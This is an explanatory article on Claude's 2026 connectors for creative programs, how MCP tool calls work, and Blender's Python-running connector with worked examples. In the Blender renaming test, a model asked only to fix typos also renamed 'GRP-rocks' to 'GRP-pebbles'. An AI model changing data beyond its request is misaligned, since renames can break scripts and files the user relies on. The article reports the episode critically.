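# Claude connectors for Adobe, Blender and other creative software

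## What Anthropic released in April 2026

On 28 April 2026, the AI company Anthropic released a set of connectors that let Claude work with software used by designers, engineers, musicians and visual artists. Claude is Anthropic's large language model (LLM), an AI system that is trained on text and can answer requests and write code. A connector is Anthropic's name for a link that lets Claude read from or act in another program or service. The release covers Adobe Creative Cloud, Blender, Ableton, Affinity, Autodesk Fusion, SketchUp, Splice and Resolume. What Claude can do varies widely between them. With Ableton it can only search manuals and other help material, while in Blender it can run Python code it has written.

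Anthropic announced the connectors in *Claude for Creative Work* (2026), where it acknowledges that Claude "can't replace taste or imagination." The company says the connectors are meant to help people try out more ideas, take on larger projects and do less repetitive work. Anthropic revised the post on 1 May, after Blender changed the form in which it would accept a donation from the company.

### How the pieces fit together

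Much creative software has an API, a set of commands that other programs can use to operate it. Studios write scripts with these commands for chores such as renaming a thousand objects or exporting every page of a catalogue. Many of the new connectors let Claude use such commands, so a person can ask for these chores in ordinary language. All the new connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for linking AI models to other software.

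Claude acts through a connector by making tool calls, which are structured requests to run one named function with stated inputs. For example, the *Splice* entry in Anthropic's connector directory lists five functions for the sound library, including "describe_a_sound" and "download_asset". If a producer asks for a dark guitar loop at about 80 beats per minute, Claude can call "describe_a_sound" with that description as the input, and Splice returns matching recordings.

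Some connectors come with skills, which are written instructions for carrying out a particular kind of task, such as retouching a portrait. Adobe's *FAQ & support* page explains that the connector lets Claude call Adobe's tools, while a skill gives it a workflow to follow. The connector works without skills. Adobe also offers a plugin that installs both, but it runs only in Cowork, a part of Claude's desktop application that requires a paid Claude plan.

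Blender has no built-in way to connect to an LLM, so users need to install an add-on (an extension that runs inside Blender), an AI application, and an MCP server, which receives Claude's tool calls and carries them out. Fusion users only have to tick a box in the preferences and install the connector in Claude's desktop application.

### Eight entries, nine connectors

People in different trades use Blender, Fusion and SketchUp to make 3D models. Blender is a free, open-source program for modelling, animation and rendering, used in games, film and architectural visualization. Engineers use Autodesk Fusion, a computer-aided design (CAD) program, to design parts and prepare them for manufacture. Trimble's SketchUp is a simpler program for modelling things like buildings, rooms and furniture.

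Two of the connectors are for image and layout software. Adobe Creative Cloud is a suite that includes Photoshop for photographs, Illustrator for vector drawing, Premiere for video and InDesign for page design. Affinity, owned by the design company Canva, combines photo editing, drawing and page layout in one application.

The rest are for music and stage visuals. Ableton makes Live, a program for composing, recording and performing music, and Push, a hardware instrument for playing Live. Splice is an online catalogue of royalty-free samples, short recordings that producers use in their own tracks. Resolume Arena and its sister program Avenue are for playing and mixing video at concerts and clubs. Resolume Wire, a companion program, lets artists make their own visuals by connecting boxes called nodes.

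Press accounts differ on the number of connectors. 9to5Mac's *Anthropic releases 9 Claude connectors for creative tools, including Blender and Adobe* gives nine in its headline but lists eight. Anthropic's post has eight entries and gives no total. The difference almost certainly comes from Resolume, whose Arena and Wire connectors share one entry in the post but have separate listings in Anthropic's directory, *Resolume Arena MCP Server* (2026) and *Resolume Wire MCP Server* (2026). Both were added in April, and users install them separately. TechRadar's *Claude can't replace taste or imagination* also lists Arena and Wire separately, while RedShark News' *Claude gets creative* lists Resolume once, for a total of eight.

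### What Claude can do in each program

Anthropic's one-line descriptions are only a rough guide to what the connectors do. Anthropic presents the Resolume connectors as a way to control live performances, but Resolume's *MCP Servers* help page describes the Arena connector as mostly a tool for building and modifying a composition, "not so much during live performances". For Blender, Anthropic's list emphasizes documentation and understanding complicated scenes, which understates what the connector can do, since it will execute any code the model writes. For Splice, Anthropic mentions only searching the catalogue, but Claude can also download individual sounds and assemble samples into "stacks", arrangements of several loops that play together.

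The Ableton connector is the most limited of the nine. Anthropic's *Ableton Knowledge* (2026) entry lists nine functions. Eight are searches, and none opens or changes a music project. In the entry, the connector's developers call it an experimental prototype and "not an official Ableton product". The April announcement omits this qualification.

An important difference among the connectors that produce or change work is whether Claude works in a project the user already has open. For SketchUp, Claude builds a new model file, which the user downloads and opens, and each round of changes produces another file with a new version number (SketchUp, 2026). In Fusion, Claude works directly in the user's current session, according to Anthropic's *Autodesk Fusion* (2026) entry. Affinity also has to be running, and Anthropic's *Affinity* (2026) entry lists a function for running scripts and another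 for saving them, so the user can run the same script again later.

The connectors also differ in cost. Every user needs a Claude account, though a free one is enough for the Adobe connector. According to Adobe's *Getting started* guide, guests with no Adobe account can use about 40 of the more than 50 tools that the company advertises.

| Connector | What Claude can do through it | What the user needs besides a Claude account | Source |
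|---|---|---|---|
| Ableton | Look up: search manuals, release notes, help articles and video transcripts | No Ableton account or subscription listed; the searches run on the user's own computer | Anthropic |
| Adobe for creativity | Create and edit: retouch photos, fill in design templates, crop and resize video | Nothing for about 40 tools; an Adobe account for more; a paid subscription for a few | Adobe, Adobe |
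| Affinity | Run code and edit: rename layers, change images in batches, build new tools | Claude's desktop application and the current Affinity application, with the user logged in | Anthropic |
| Autodesk Fusion | Run code and edit: inspect, create and change geometry in the open design | A Fusion subscription and Claude's desktop application | Anthropic, Anthropic |
| Blender | Run code: analyse a scene, change its objects, add tools to the interface | Blender 5.1 or newer (free), the add-on and the MCP server | Blender |
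| Resolume Arena | Edit and control live: load clips, add or remove effects and layers | Arena 7.26 or newer and Claude's desktop application | Resolume |
| Resolume Wire | Edit and control live: create nodes, connect them and set their values | Wire 7.26 or newer and Claude's desktop application | Resolume |
| SketchUp | Create a file: build a new 3D model from a description or a picture | A Trimble ID; free users can make 30 models before they must pay for a subscription | SketchUp |
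| Splice | Search and create: find samples, assemble stacks, download sounds | A free Splice account to search and build stacks; a paid plan and one credit per new sample to download | Splice |

Several of these connectors have changed since April. Anthropic's *Adobe* entry now also covers Acrobat, Adobe's PDF program, which Claude can use to reorder pages, edit text and redact sensitive passages. In August, SketchUp still described its connector as version 1 and said later versions would do more.

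### The five uses Anthropic proposes

The first use on Anthropic's list is tutoring. A beginner can ask Claude to explain an unfamiliar feature, such as Blender's modifier stack (the ordered operations Blender applies to a shape), or to walk through a sound synthesis technique. Of the listed uses, only tutoring can be done with a connector that just looks things up, like Ableton's. Resolume argues that tutoring is useful in Wire, where a newcomer has to learn what many different nodes do. Claude can explain them and then build an example for the user to take apart.

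Anthropic also suggests using Claude Code, its tool for programmers, to write scripts and plugins that add functions to a program. Claude Code can produce a custom shader (a small program that computes how a surface or image looks) or a procedural animation, and the user keeps the code and can modify it. People who do not program can do some of this through the Blender and Affinity connectors, since Claude can run the code and add the resulting tool to the interface.

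Another proposed use is for Claude to move work between programs by translating file formats, restructuring data and keeping the parts of a project consistent across design, 3D and audio software. No single connector does this, and the user would normally need one for each program. Krenisky (2026), in *How to Improve Your Fusion Workflow with the Claude Desktop Connector*, an article on Autodesk's site, gives a modest example in which Claude collects pictures and specifications from Fusion and, if the user has a connector for a presentation program, puts them into slides. For the fourth use, exploring designs, Anthropic points to Claude Design, a separate product for sketching software interfaces.

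The last use is repetitive production work, where the software makers' own accounts best support Anthropic's claims. Krenisky describes preparing a design review for an assembly with many parts, which involves isolating each part, capturing it from several angles and copying out its material and weight. In a promotional article, Krenisky estimates that this takes an hour by hand and a few minutes with Claude. The article also says the connector is not yet reliable enough for complex models or production-ready designs. Resolume gives the example of an event that needs a separate video clip for each performer or team member. The artist designs one clip, and Claude makes the others from a list of names.

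### What existed before

By the time of the announcement, Claude had been operating Blender for more than a year through third-party software. CGWORLD (2025) reported that the developer Siddharth Ahuja released version 1.1.0 of BlenderMCP, an open-source add-on, on 24 March 2025. It could send a written description to Rodin, Deemos's AI generator of 3D objects, and place the result in a Blender scene. Creative Bloq's *Vibe rendering has arrived* introduced the add-on to artists as a way to model and arrange scenes with prompts.

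Hackaday's *MCP Blender Addon Lets AI Take The Wheel And Wield The Tools* (2025) showed a beach scene made from a public library of 3D objects and a cabin in the woods modelled on a reference picture. It also cautioned that the add-on depends on letting arbitrary Python code run. Blender's official connector depends on this too. Ahuja's project continues alongside the official connector, now under the name mcp-for-blender, according to PyPI's *blender-mcp* page.

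Claude already had official connectors for design software before April 2026. Anthropic opened its connector directory on 14 July 2025, and Anthropic's *Discover tools that work with Claude* (2025) lists Canva and the interface-design program Figma among the first connectors.

Adobe had already brought some of its programs to ChatGPT, made by Anthropic's main rival, OpenAI. On 10 December 2025 it made Photoshop, Acrobat and its template-based design program Express free to use there (Adobe, 2025). Users typed the name of a program followed by an instruction, and could then adjust settings such as brightness with sliders. The Claude connector covers more of Adobe's suite, including Premiere and InDesign, and doesn't require users to name a program (Adobe, 2026). They describe the result they want, and the connector selects the tools and their order. One day before the Claude connector's release,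 Adobe opened a public test of its own assistant, Firefly AI Assistant, which it recommends to people who want the full range of functions. By July 2026 Adobe also offered the same kind of connector for OpenAI's ChatGPT Work and Codex.

### Partnerships with three art schools

At the same time, Anthropic announced that it was working with three programmes that teach art and design students to use computation. They are Art and Computation at Rhode Island School of Design (RISD), Fundamentals of AI for Creatives at Ringling College of Art and Design in Florida, and the MA/MFA in Computational Arts at Goldsmiths, University of London. Students and teachers would get access to Claude and the new connectors. In return, Anthropic wanted feedback on what creative practitioners need. It hoped to add more institutions later.

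The RISD programme is new and belongs to a recently founded department of Computation, Technology and Culture. RISD's *Art and Computation* page tells applicants that the school is still building up facilities and networks. Opinion at the school is divided. In the Brown Daily Herald's *On RISD's campus, AI remains contentious issue* (2026), published in the month of the announcement, Dimitris Papadopoulos, who advises RISD's teachers on course design, described course policies that run from "zero AI" to full engagement. He also said that the computation department could hardly ignore the technology. RISD has held more than a dozen courses on AI and its implications for writing and art since ChatGPT appeared.

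Anthropic has reported no results from the three programmes named in its announcement. In September 2026, the post still described the students' access in the future tense and listed no additional schools.

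## How a request travels from Claude to a creative program

Four pieces of software are involved when someone asks Claude to change a design. The AI application, such as Claude Desktop, receives the request and displays the answer. The model works out what to do. An MCP server makes the creative program's functions available to the application, which exchanges messages with the server through a component called the MCP client. The creative program then changes the design.

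### The sequence of messages

The standard's current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), defines the messages for listing and calling tools. A typical request goes like this:

1. The client connects to the server.
2. The client sends a "tools/list" message. The server replies with a list of its tools, giving each one's name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it accepts.
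3. The application passes this list to the model together with the user's request. The model picks a tool and writes the inputs for it.
4. The client sends the tool's name and the inputs to the server in a "tools/call" message.
5. The server carries out the function and returns a result.
6. The client passes the result to the model, which either asks for another call or answers the user.

Steps 3 to 6 repeat until the model has finished or needs something from the user. The client can keep a copy of the tool list instead of fetching it for every request.

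To call a tool, the model writes the tool's name and some inputs in a form that the application recognizes, and the client turns them into an MCP message for the server. The model never sends or receives MCP messages itself. Because every call passes through the application, the application can hold one back until the user approves it. It also means the model has to choose a tool based only on its name, description and inputs. If a developer describes two tools in nearly the same words, the model may well pick the wrong one.

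The first step has changed since the connectors came out. The version of the standard in force in April, Model Context Protocol (2025), had the same sequence for choosing and calling tools. But every connection had to begin with a handshake that opened a session between client and server, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's comparison of the two versions. A new version on 28 July 2026 removed both the handshake and the session, which Model Context Protocol (2026) calls the highlight of the release. Each request now carries the protocol version and the client's details, so a company that runs many copies of its server can let any of them answer. Anthropic began adding support for the new version to its products in July, according to its *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

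Without sessions, a server needs another way to tell which piece of work a call belongs to. The Model Context Protocol specification suggests that a tool that creates something, such as a shopping basket, return an identifier for it, which the model then includes in later calls. In a design service, the identifier could refer to a document.

### An example: renaming 40 layers

This example is illustrative, and its tools are invented. A designer has a document with layers named "Layer 1" to "Layer 40" and asks Claude to rename them "icon-01" to "icon-40". The server has a tool called "list_layers", which returns the name and identifier of every layer, and another that renames a single layer. In JSON, a text format for structured data, the server's description of the renaming tool could look like this:

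```json
{
  "name": "rename_layer",
  "description": "Rename one layer in the open document",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "layer_id": { "type": "string" },
      "new_name": { "type": "string" }
    },
    "required": ["layer_id", "new_name"]
  }
}
```

Claude first needs the identifiers, so it asks for a call to "list_layers". Then it asks for the first renaming, and the client sends this message (shown without the version and client details):

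```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "rename_layer",
    "arguments": { "layer_id": "L01", "new_name": "icon-01" }
  }
}
```

The server renames the layer and replies:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [
      { "type": "text", "text": "Renamed layer L01 to icon-01" }
    ],
    "isError": false
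  }
}
```

The client uses the matching "id" numbers to identify which request the reply belongs to. There are 39 layers left, so the job takes 41 calls in all, or 42 if Claude lists the layers again at the end to check. Some applications let a model issue several calls at once, which cuts the waiting time, but the server still has to handle 40 separate renamings and the model has to read 40 replies.

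A tool for batches makes the job much shorter. The call below shows two of the 40 entries:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "rename_layers",
    "arguments": {
      "renames": [
        { "layer_id": "L01", "new_name": "icon-01" },
        { "layer_id": "L02", "new_name": "icon-02" }
      ]
    }
  }
}
```

Now Claude needs two calls, or three with the check. But the developer has to decide what happens if one of the layers is locked. The server could rename the other 39 or leave all 40 alone, and unless its reply makes clear which it did, Claude may tell the designer that everything worked.

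Some servers, including those for Affinity and Blender, have a tool that runs code. With this tool, Claude can write a short loop that finds the layers and renames them all in a single call. The developer doesn't have to foresee the need for a renaming tool, but the code-running tool will also run code that does far more than rename layers.

### Local and hosted servers

The connectors for Blender, Affinity, Fusion and Resolume use local servers, which run on the user's computer, because they work with a program that is open there. Adobe's connector uses a hosted server, which runs on Adobe's machines.

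| | Local server | Hosted server |
|---|---|---|
| Where the user can run it | Claude's desktop application | All of Claude's apps, including the website and the phone app |
| Where files go | They can stay on the user's disk, but whatever the server returns goes to Claude | Files that the job needs go to the software maker |
| How the user signs in | Often just by being logged in to the creative program, if it has accounts | On the software maker's login page, for tools that need an account |
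| If the creative program is closed | Calls that need the program fail | Calls still work, because the desktop program plays no part |

Claude runs in data centres, so any layer names, measurements or pictures in a server's reply must leave the user's computer before Claude can use them, even if the server is local.

Claude's website accepts only hosted connectors (Anthropic calls them remote), while the desktop application also accepts local ones, as Anthropic explains in its user guide. A developer can package a local server as a desktop extension, a file that installs with a single click, according to Anthropic's *Claude.ai Documentation*.

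Hosted connectors commonly use OAuth, a standard way of granting one service access to another. The user logs in on the software maker's own page, and the maker issues Claude a digital key, so Claude never receives the password. A developer can delay the login until Claude calls a tool that needs an account. The specification lets a server show users different tools depending on what their accounts permit. According to Anthropic's help material, if the access lapses, Claude's settings page shows a "Reconnect" button and the user has to sign in again.

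The difference matters more now that Claude can work while the user is away. Since July 2026, Cowork has been able to run tasks on remote machines and continue after the user closes a laptop, according to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026). A hosted connector suits this kind of work, but a long job in Fusion or Blender still needs a computer that is awake with the program open.

### Why other AI models can use the same server

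A server receives the same kind of "tools/call" message whichever model chose the tool. Any AI application with an MCP client can request the list of tools and call them, so the software maker doesn't have to write a new server for each model. This helps explain how Adobe could offer the same kind of connector for OpenAI's products within a few months.

According to Techzine, Anthropic transferred MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, in December 2025 and no longer runs the standard alone. By July 2026, developers were downloading the main software kits for building MCP clients and servers almost half a billion times a month, according to Model Context Protocol. Skills are also portable, at least in principle, because Anthropic published its format for them as an open standard in December 2025.

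A server that works well with Claude may need changes for another application. Anthropic tells developers that Claude supports only part of MCP and sets its own limits on message size and waiting times. Claude's sign-in process also differs from the general specification in a few ways, which Anthropic's *Building custom connectors* calls the most common stumbling block. Models also differ in how well they choose tools and fill in the inputs, so the same server can give good results with one model and poor results with another.

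### What limits the results

Claude can only use the functions that the server exposes. For example, Anthropic's *tldraw* entry lists six tools in the connector for tldraw, an online drawing board. Three create, update and delete shapes, two save and read checkpoints, and one is a "read me" for drawing diagrams. Claude can draw and revise a flowchart with these, but none is for exporting the result as a PDF. Anthropic also warns in the entry that it doesn't control which tools developers offer and can't verify that they will stay the same, so a task that works one month could fail the next if the developer removes or changes a tool.

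Another limit is whether Claude receives a picture of its work. The Model Context Protocol specification allows results to contain text, images and audio, but each developer decides what a tool returns. Text is enough for the renaming example, but if the designer had asked Claude to name each layer after what it shows, Claude would have needed an image of every layer. It would also need an image to balance a page layout or fix a badly placed object in a 3D scene. Without one, it has to work from names and coordinates. Image quality also matters, and Claude Opus 4.7, released 12 days before the connectors, added support for higher-resolution images.

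Models can also take in only a limited amount at once. This limit, the context window, is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The user's messages, tool descriptions and the results of earlier calls all take up room in it. A server that returns every property of every object in a large scene can fill much of the window with details Claude doesn't need.

Claude's context window has grown, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, released in February 2026, could take in a million tokens in a test version. Since November 2025, Claude's apps have summarized earlier messages when a conversation nears the limit, so that it can continue. But a summary can leave out details such as a layer's identifier, which Claude then has to look up again.

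Whether Claude can recover from an error depends a lot on how the server reports it. The specification defines two kinds of error. A protocol error means that the request itself is wrong, for example because it names a tool that doesn't exist. Models are less likely to recover from these, and the client doesn't have to pass them on. A tool execution error means that the function ran into a problem, such as a value outside the permitted range. The client should pass this kind to the model so that it can correct the inputs and try again. Claude can do more with a specific message such as "Layer L17 is locked" than with "operation failed".

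If information is missing, the server can also request it from the user during a call. The server replies that it needs input, the application asks the user, and the client resends the call with the answer. A developer could use this to have the user confirm a deletion.

A call can succeed and still produce the wrong result. If Claude moves a chair to coordinates inside a wall, the server may correctly report that it moved the chair. Claude will only find the mistake if it checks the scene, either by looking at an image or by comparing positions.

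### Editors inside Claude

Most connectors put their results into the conversation as text, images or files. Interactive connectors, which Anthropic introduced in January 2026, also show the other program's interface there. They use MCP Apps, an extension of the standard that lets a server supply an interface along with its tools. Anthropic's *Your favorite work tools are now interactive connectors inside Claude* says that these interfaces can run in any AI product that supports the extension. TechInformed noted that the proposal for MCP Apps drew on earlier work by OpenAI, and Anthropic's documentation explains how to build one app for both Claude and ChatGPT.

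On 10 November 2026, Anthropic released an upgrade that lets software makers embed their apps in Claude. Anthropic's *Working with Claude Sheets, Whiteboards, and Interactive Connectors* (2026) gives Adobe and the team-software company Atlassian as examples. An app can now open in a panel beside the conversation or fill the whole window, according to Anthropic's *Use interactive connectors in Claude*. The user can work in the app directly or ask Claude to make a change.

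The German site KIberblick reported that two of these apps, Atlassian's Confluence and the note-taking program Notion, open as full editors with the user logged in. Adobe is the only company that KIberblick's *Claude arbeitet jetzt direkt in Asana und Canva* (2026) names from the April release, with retouching images and redacting PDFs as examples. The article doesn't mention a full version of Photoshop or any other Adobe editor. It covers Canva's online design service but doesn't mention the company's Affinity application.

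For visual work, the main benefit is that the user can watch the changes appear and correct them immediately. If Claude places a heading slightly too low, dragging it up is easier than describing the right position. Claude can still take only the actions in the editor that the app's developer has made available, and the user approves them as with any other connector.

The interfaces shown in the conversation are web pages in a sealed-off frame. They can contact only the outside sites that the server declared in advance, and they exchange messages with Claude in JSON-RPC, the format used in the renaming example. A program that runs only on the desktop, such as Blender, would need a web interface before it could appear in the conversation.

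In mid-November, the new views were still in public preview. Anthropic was gradually releasing them on the web and in the desktop application, on free and paid plans, but not yet on phones. Users who had already allowed all of a connector's tools would get its new functions automatically. The owner of a company's Claude account can turn off the embedded interfaces and keep the connector's text functions.

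## Blender: running Python that Claude writes

With the Blender connector, Claude changes a scene by writing a Python script that Blender runs. Blender has Python built in, along with an API called "bpy" that covers most of what a user can do through menus and buttons. Claude can therefore do far more than a fixed list of commands would allow, but the quality of each result depends on the script.

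### What the user installs

The user needs Blender 5.1 or newer, an AI application, the add-on, which receives code inside Blender, and the MCP server, which sends it. *AI developer Anthropic becomes Blender's latest Corporate Patron* (Thacker, 2026) describes the connector as an extension to Claude Desktop. Users can add the connector from Anthropic's directory, but its entry there, *Blender* (Anthropic, 2026), directs them to Blender for the add-on.

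The user can install the add-on with two drags from Blender's website into the program's window. One adds the repository of Blender Lab, the project's space for experimental work, and the other installs the add-on. Blender then notifies the user when a new version comes out. The user can also download the add-on as a file, but then has to watch for updates.

Blender Lab developed both the server and the add-on. In November 2025, Thacker (2025) listed a link to LLMs among the Lab's proposed projects, for which the Blender Foundation was still seeking sponsors and academic partners. The link was available five months later. The server also works with models other than Claude. Blender's installation instructions refer readers to llama.cpp, a free program for running AI models on a personal computer, and a screenshot in Blender's documentation shows the server running in llama.cpp's web interface.

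### From a sentence to a running script

One of Blender's published examples uses a demo file called "Scattering Pebbles". The user asks which objects have the material "pebbles". Blender doesn't publish the code from its tests, but a model could answer with a script like this:

```python
import bpy

names = []
for obj in bpy.data.objects:
    for slot in obj.material_slots:
        if slot.material and slot.material.name == "pebbles":
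            names.append(obj.name)
            break

result = {"objects": names}
```

The script goes through every object in the file, looks at each of its materials and notes the object's name if one of them matches. It travels to Blender and back as follows:

1. Claude calls the tool "execute_blender_code", with the script as the input.
2. The MCP server puts the script in a JSON message and sends it to port 9876, a numbered channel on the user's computer where the add-on is listening.
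3. The add-on runs the script in the open Blender session.
4. The add-on returns whatever the script stored in the variable "result", plus any text the script printed.
5. The server passes this on to Claude Desktop, and Claude writes the answer.

The format of the messages appears in a guide by the developer taosiuman, in *Blender MCP Server Connection Skill*. For this example, the add-on's reply would look roughly like this, cut here to two of the seven objects in Blender's published result:

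```json
{
  "status": "ok",
  "result": {
    "objects": ["GEO-pebble", "GEO-pebble.001"]
  }
}
```

If the script fails, the reply has the status "error" and includes Python's error report, which normally gives the line where the script stopped. Claude can use this to fix the script and try again. For slow jobs, a script can give the add-on a function that checks whether the work has finished, and the add-on waits until it has before replying.

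### Named tools and free-form code

The official server has 21 tools, according to the tables in taosiuman's guide. Only two of them accept free-form Python.

| Purpose | Tools | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Run Python | 2 | Run a script in the open session, or on a saved file in a separate Blender process |
| Inspect | 7 | Summarize the scene or one object; list a file's contents, missing files and linked libraries |
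| Capture images and layout | 5 | Take screenshots, describe the window layout, render the view or a thumbnail to a file |
| Navigate | 4 | Switch to another tab or editor, or centre the view on an object |
| Search documentation | 3 | Look things up in Blender's manual and Python reference |

None of the other 19 tools creates, moves, edits or deletes an object, so Claude has to write code even to move a cube one metre to the left. Those tools mostly help it find out what is in the scene, look up the right command and check the result in a screenshot.

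The named tools that work in the open session also rely on Python. The add-on has no commands of its own and only runs the code it receives, according to Glama's *blender-lab-mcp-client*, which documents a third-party program for the add-on. A call to "get_objects_summary" must therefore reach Blender as a script that the server's developers wrote in advance. Such a tool does the same thing every time, whereas Claude may write a different script each time someone asks the same question.

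The add-on stops scripts from doing a few things, such as quitting Blender or reloading its factory settings. This keeps Claude from accidentally ending the session, but it doesn't protect the user's files. Blender warns that the code runs without any safeguards for data.

### The Classroom test

Blender's most detailed example is a test on Classroom, a demo scene it also uses to measure rendering speed. Blender chose it because it resembles the files artists produce in real work, including objects that could be simpler.

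The surfaces of 3D objects consist of polygons, small flat faces. More polygons allow finer detail but take up more memory, which is a waste if the object is too small in the picture for anyone to see the detail. Blender asked an LLM, which it doesn't name, to find objects with many polygons that look small from the camera. The model compared each object's polygon count with the area it covers on screen, and two objects stood out:

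- "alphabet", at the back of the room, has about 20,000 polygons. It is flat, so an artist could replace it with a picture on a simple surface and lose very little.
- "coat 1" has about 37,000, mostly because of a Subsurf modifier, which smooths a shape by dividing its polygons into smaller ones. The artist could turn the modifier down.

The model had found two good candidates, but its polygon count for the coat was wrong. The coat also has a Solidify modifier, which thickens a thin surface by adding a second layer, doubling the number of polygons. The model missed it because it had counted only the modifiers that are on in the viewport, the window in which the artist works. Artists often turn a modifier off in the viewport and leave it on for the final render, so that a heavy scene stays responsive while they work.

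It is an easy mistake to make in code. This script, again an illustration, uses a standard way of counting polygons after modifiers:

```python
import bpy

depsgraph = bpy.context.evaluated_depsgraph_get()
counts = {}

for obj in bpy.context.scene.objects:
    if obj.type == "MESH":
        evaluated = obj.evaluated_get(depsgraph)
        mesh = evaluated.to_mesh()
        counts[obj.name] = len(mesh.polygons)
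        evaluated.to_mesh_clear()

result = {"polygons": counts}
```

The script applies the modifiers that are enabled in the viewport before it counts. A modifier enabled only for rendering doesn't affect the count, because the "depsgraph" the script uses describes the scene as the viewport shows it.

The Solidify modifier roughly doubles the coat's polygon count, from 37,000 to 74,000. The coat therefore has about 3.7 times as many polygons as the alphabet, rather than the 1.85 times given in the first analysis. The two objects together have about 94,000 polygons instead of 57,000, so the first analysis left out almost 40% of the total.

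The error also affects the advice. Each level of the Subsurf modifier divides a four-sided polygon into four, so turning it down by one level removes about three quarters of the polygons. This would save roughly 28,000 polygons based on the first count, but the actual saving in the render is about 55,000.

The mistake did little harm here because the coat was already at the top of the list. But an object with 10,000 polygons in the viewport and 80,000 in the render might not have made the list at all. The model wouldn't have seen an error message, because a script like this runs normally and returns a believable number. Someone has to know that the viewport and the render can differ, and either ask for the render count or check for modifiers that are on only in the render.

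The prompt was partly at fault, because it mentioned only the camera's point of view when Blender wanted to know about the final render. Blender also points out that Simplify, a setting that can reduce subdivision across a whole scene, would have skewed the analysis if it had been on.

### Renaming, searching and documenting

Blender published five shorter examples, all using the "Scattering Pebbles" file. The simplest is a search for objects with the material "pebbles", and a user can check the answer by looking through the file.

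Another prompt asked for the object with the most polygons, and the answer was "GEO-ground", with 4,096 faces. A 64 by 64 grid has exactly that many, so the figure is probably for the bare ground. In this file, Blender also scatters copies of several pebble models across the ground, which would add many more polygons to the render. As with the coat, the answer depends on what the user wants to count.

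Two prompts were about names. Blender calls the items stored in a file data-blocks. They include objects, materials, lights and textures, and large projects often have hundreds with names like "Area.001". When Blender asked the model to fix typos in these names, it made three changes:

| Old name | New name | Reason the model gave |
|---|---|---|
| GRP-rocks | GRP-pebbles | The scene has only pebbles, no rocks |
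| LGT-Lights | LGT-lights | Inconsistent capital letter |
| Compositing Nodetree | Compositing Node Tree | "Nodetree" should be two words |

The model went beyond fixing typos when it changed "rocks" to "pebbles". The new name may be better, but the request didn't cover it, and this prompt didn't require the model to ask first. Renaming a data-block can affect work outside the file, because scripts and other Blender files often refer to it by name.

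The other renaming prompt was for more descriptive names, to be applied only after approval. The model proposed 18, including "CAM-main" for "Camera" and "GEO-pebble-B" for "GEO-pebble.001". The new names follow the file's existing prefixes, but some are questionable. The model proposed "LGT-sun-key" and "LGT-sun-fill" for two lights whose old names, "Area" and "Area.001", suggest that they are area lights, and Blender has a separate type of light called Sun. The approval step gives the artist a chance to catch this.

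The most ambitious prompt was to document a Geometry Nodes setup. Geometry Nodes is Blender's system for building shapes by connecting boxes that each perform one operation. A large setup can be hard to follow, even for the person who made it. The model put four coloured, labelled frames around groups of nodes and wrote a long explanation in a text block inside the file.

Much of the explanation looks useful. It traces how the setup scatters large, medium and small pebbles, gives the range of sizes for each, and observes that the user has no setting for reshuffling the pebbles. But it includes at least one doubtful claim. For the medium and small pebbles, it describes the density as a product of three values:

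density = mask × factor × second value

The mask controls where pebbles may appear. In this formula, halving the mask value halves the density, however many constants multiply it, so the model's claim that multiplying twice makes the density fall off more sharply near the edges of the mask is wrong. It would be right only if the second value also changed with the mask, and the model's diagram of the nodes shows no such connection. Blender published the explanation without comment, and an artist who inherited the file could easily take it as correct.

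### Prompts still to try

Blender also lists ten prompts that it has yet to explore. Some should suit a script well:

- translate the names of all data-blocks from French to English
- find meshes with bad normals (the directions that tell Blender which side of a face is the outside)
- find objects with uneven scaling
- check a file against a list of rules, for example that every object has a material and that no file path works on only one computer

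In other prompts, a user might ask for a diagnosis, such as why a character's mesh doesn't move with its skeleton, why a surface has strange shadows, how to stop Blender from running out of memory, or why an exported video won't play in a browser. These are harder because several faults can cause the same symptom. To diagnose the strange shadows, the model would probably need to look at an image as well as the data. Of the remaining two prompts, one is a request for sculpting brushes suited to tree branches, and the other is for a node setup that saves a picture in both standard and high dynamic range.

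The official examples, in both the published tests and this list, involve understanding, checking and tidying a scene that an artist has already made. None of them involves building an object from scratch. Claude can try to do that, since the connector runs any script, but Blender offers no evidence of how well it works. Blender says that success depends on the model, but doesn't report how many attempts each example took.

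### Ahuja's community project

Siddharth Ahuja's older project has attracted users mainly because it can build scenes from a description. Its first version appeared on PyPI, the public library of Python packages, on 8 March 2025. Version 1.1.0 followed on 13 March, 11 days before the release date CGWORLD gave. PyPI had recorded about 3.9 million downloads by autumn 2026, but these include automated downloads by software-testing systems, so the number of users is much smaller.

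Both projects use an add-on and a server, and both let the model run Python in the open scene. They differ mainly in their other features. Ahuja's *BlenderMCP* has only nine tools, several of which import content from outside Blender.

| | Official server | Ahuja's project |
|---|---|---|
| Blender version | 5.1 or newer | 3.0 or newer |
| Tools | 21 | 9 |
| Looking at the scene | Screenshots and renders | Several angles at once, wireframe and X-ray views, strips of animation frames |
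| Documentation search | Manual and Python reference | No separate tool |
| Ready-made objects | No separate tool | Poly Haven, Sketchfab and Poly Pizza |
| AI-generated objects | No separate tool | Tripo, Hyper3D Rodin and Hunyuan3D |
| Limits on scripts | Blocks quitting Blender and resetting its settings | Optional safe mode |

The asset libraries make it much easier to fill a scene quickly. If a user asks for overcast light and a rusty wall, Claude can find and apply a suitable sky image and metal texture from Poly Haven, which offers about 2,400 free assets. Poly Pizza has around 10,600 simple models. About 69% of these require the user to credit the creator, so the add-on stores the credit line with the imported object. Downloads from Poly Haven can freeze Blender until they finish.

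Safe mode checks each script before it runs. It blocks code that reads or writes files directly, starts other programs or uses the network. It then returns the reason to the model so that the model can try another way. Ordinary modelling, rendering and saving still work. Safe mode is off unless the user turns it on.

By default, the project collects an anonymous record of which tools people use and whether those tools work. It collects prompts, code and screenshots only from users who opt in, and *BlenderMCP* says the data may help train AI models. Users can turn off all collection.

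Ahuja's package was called "blender-mcp", while the official code is in a repository called "blender_mcp", and the similar names have caused some confusion. In September 2026 Ahuja renamed the package "mcp-for-blender" because, according to PyPI, the new name describes it more clearly. Existing installations continue to work under the old name.

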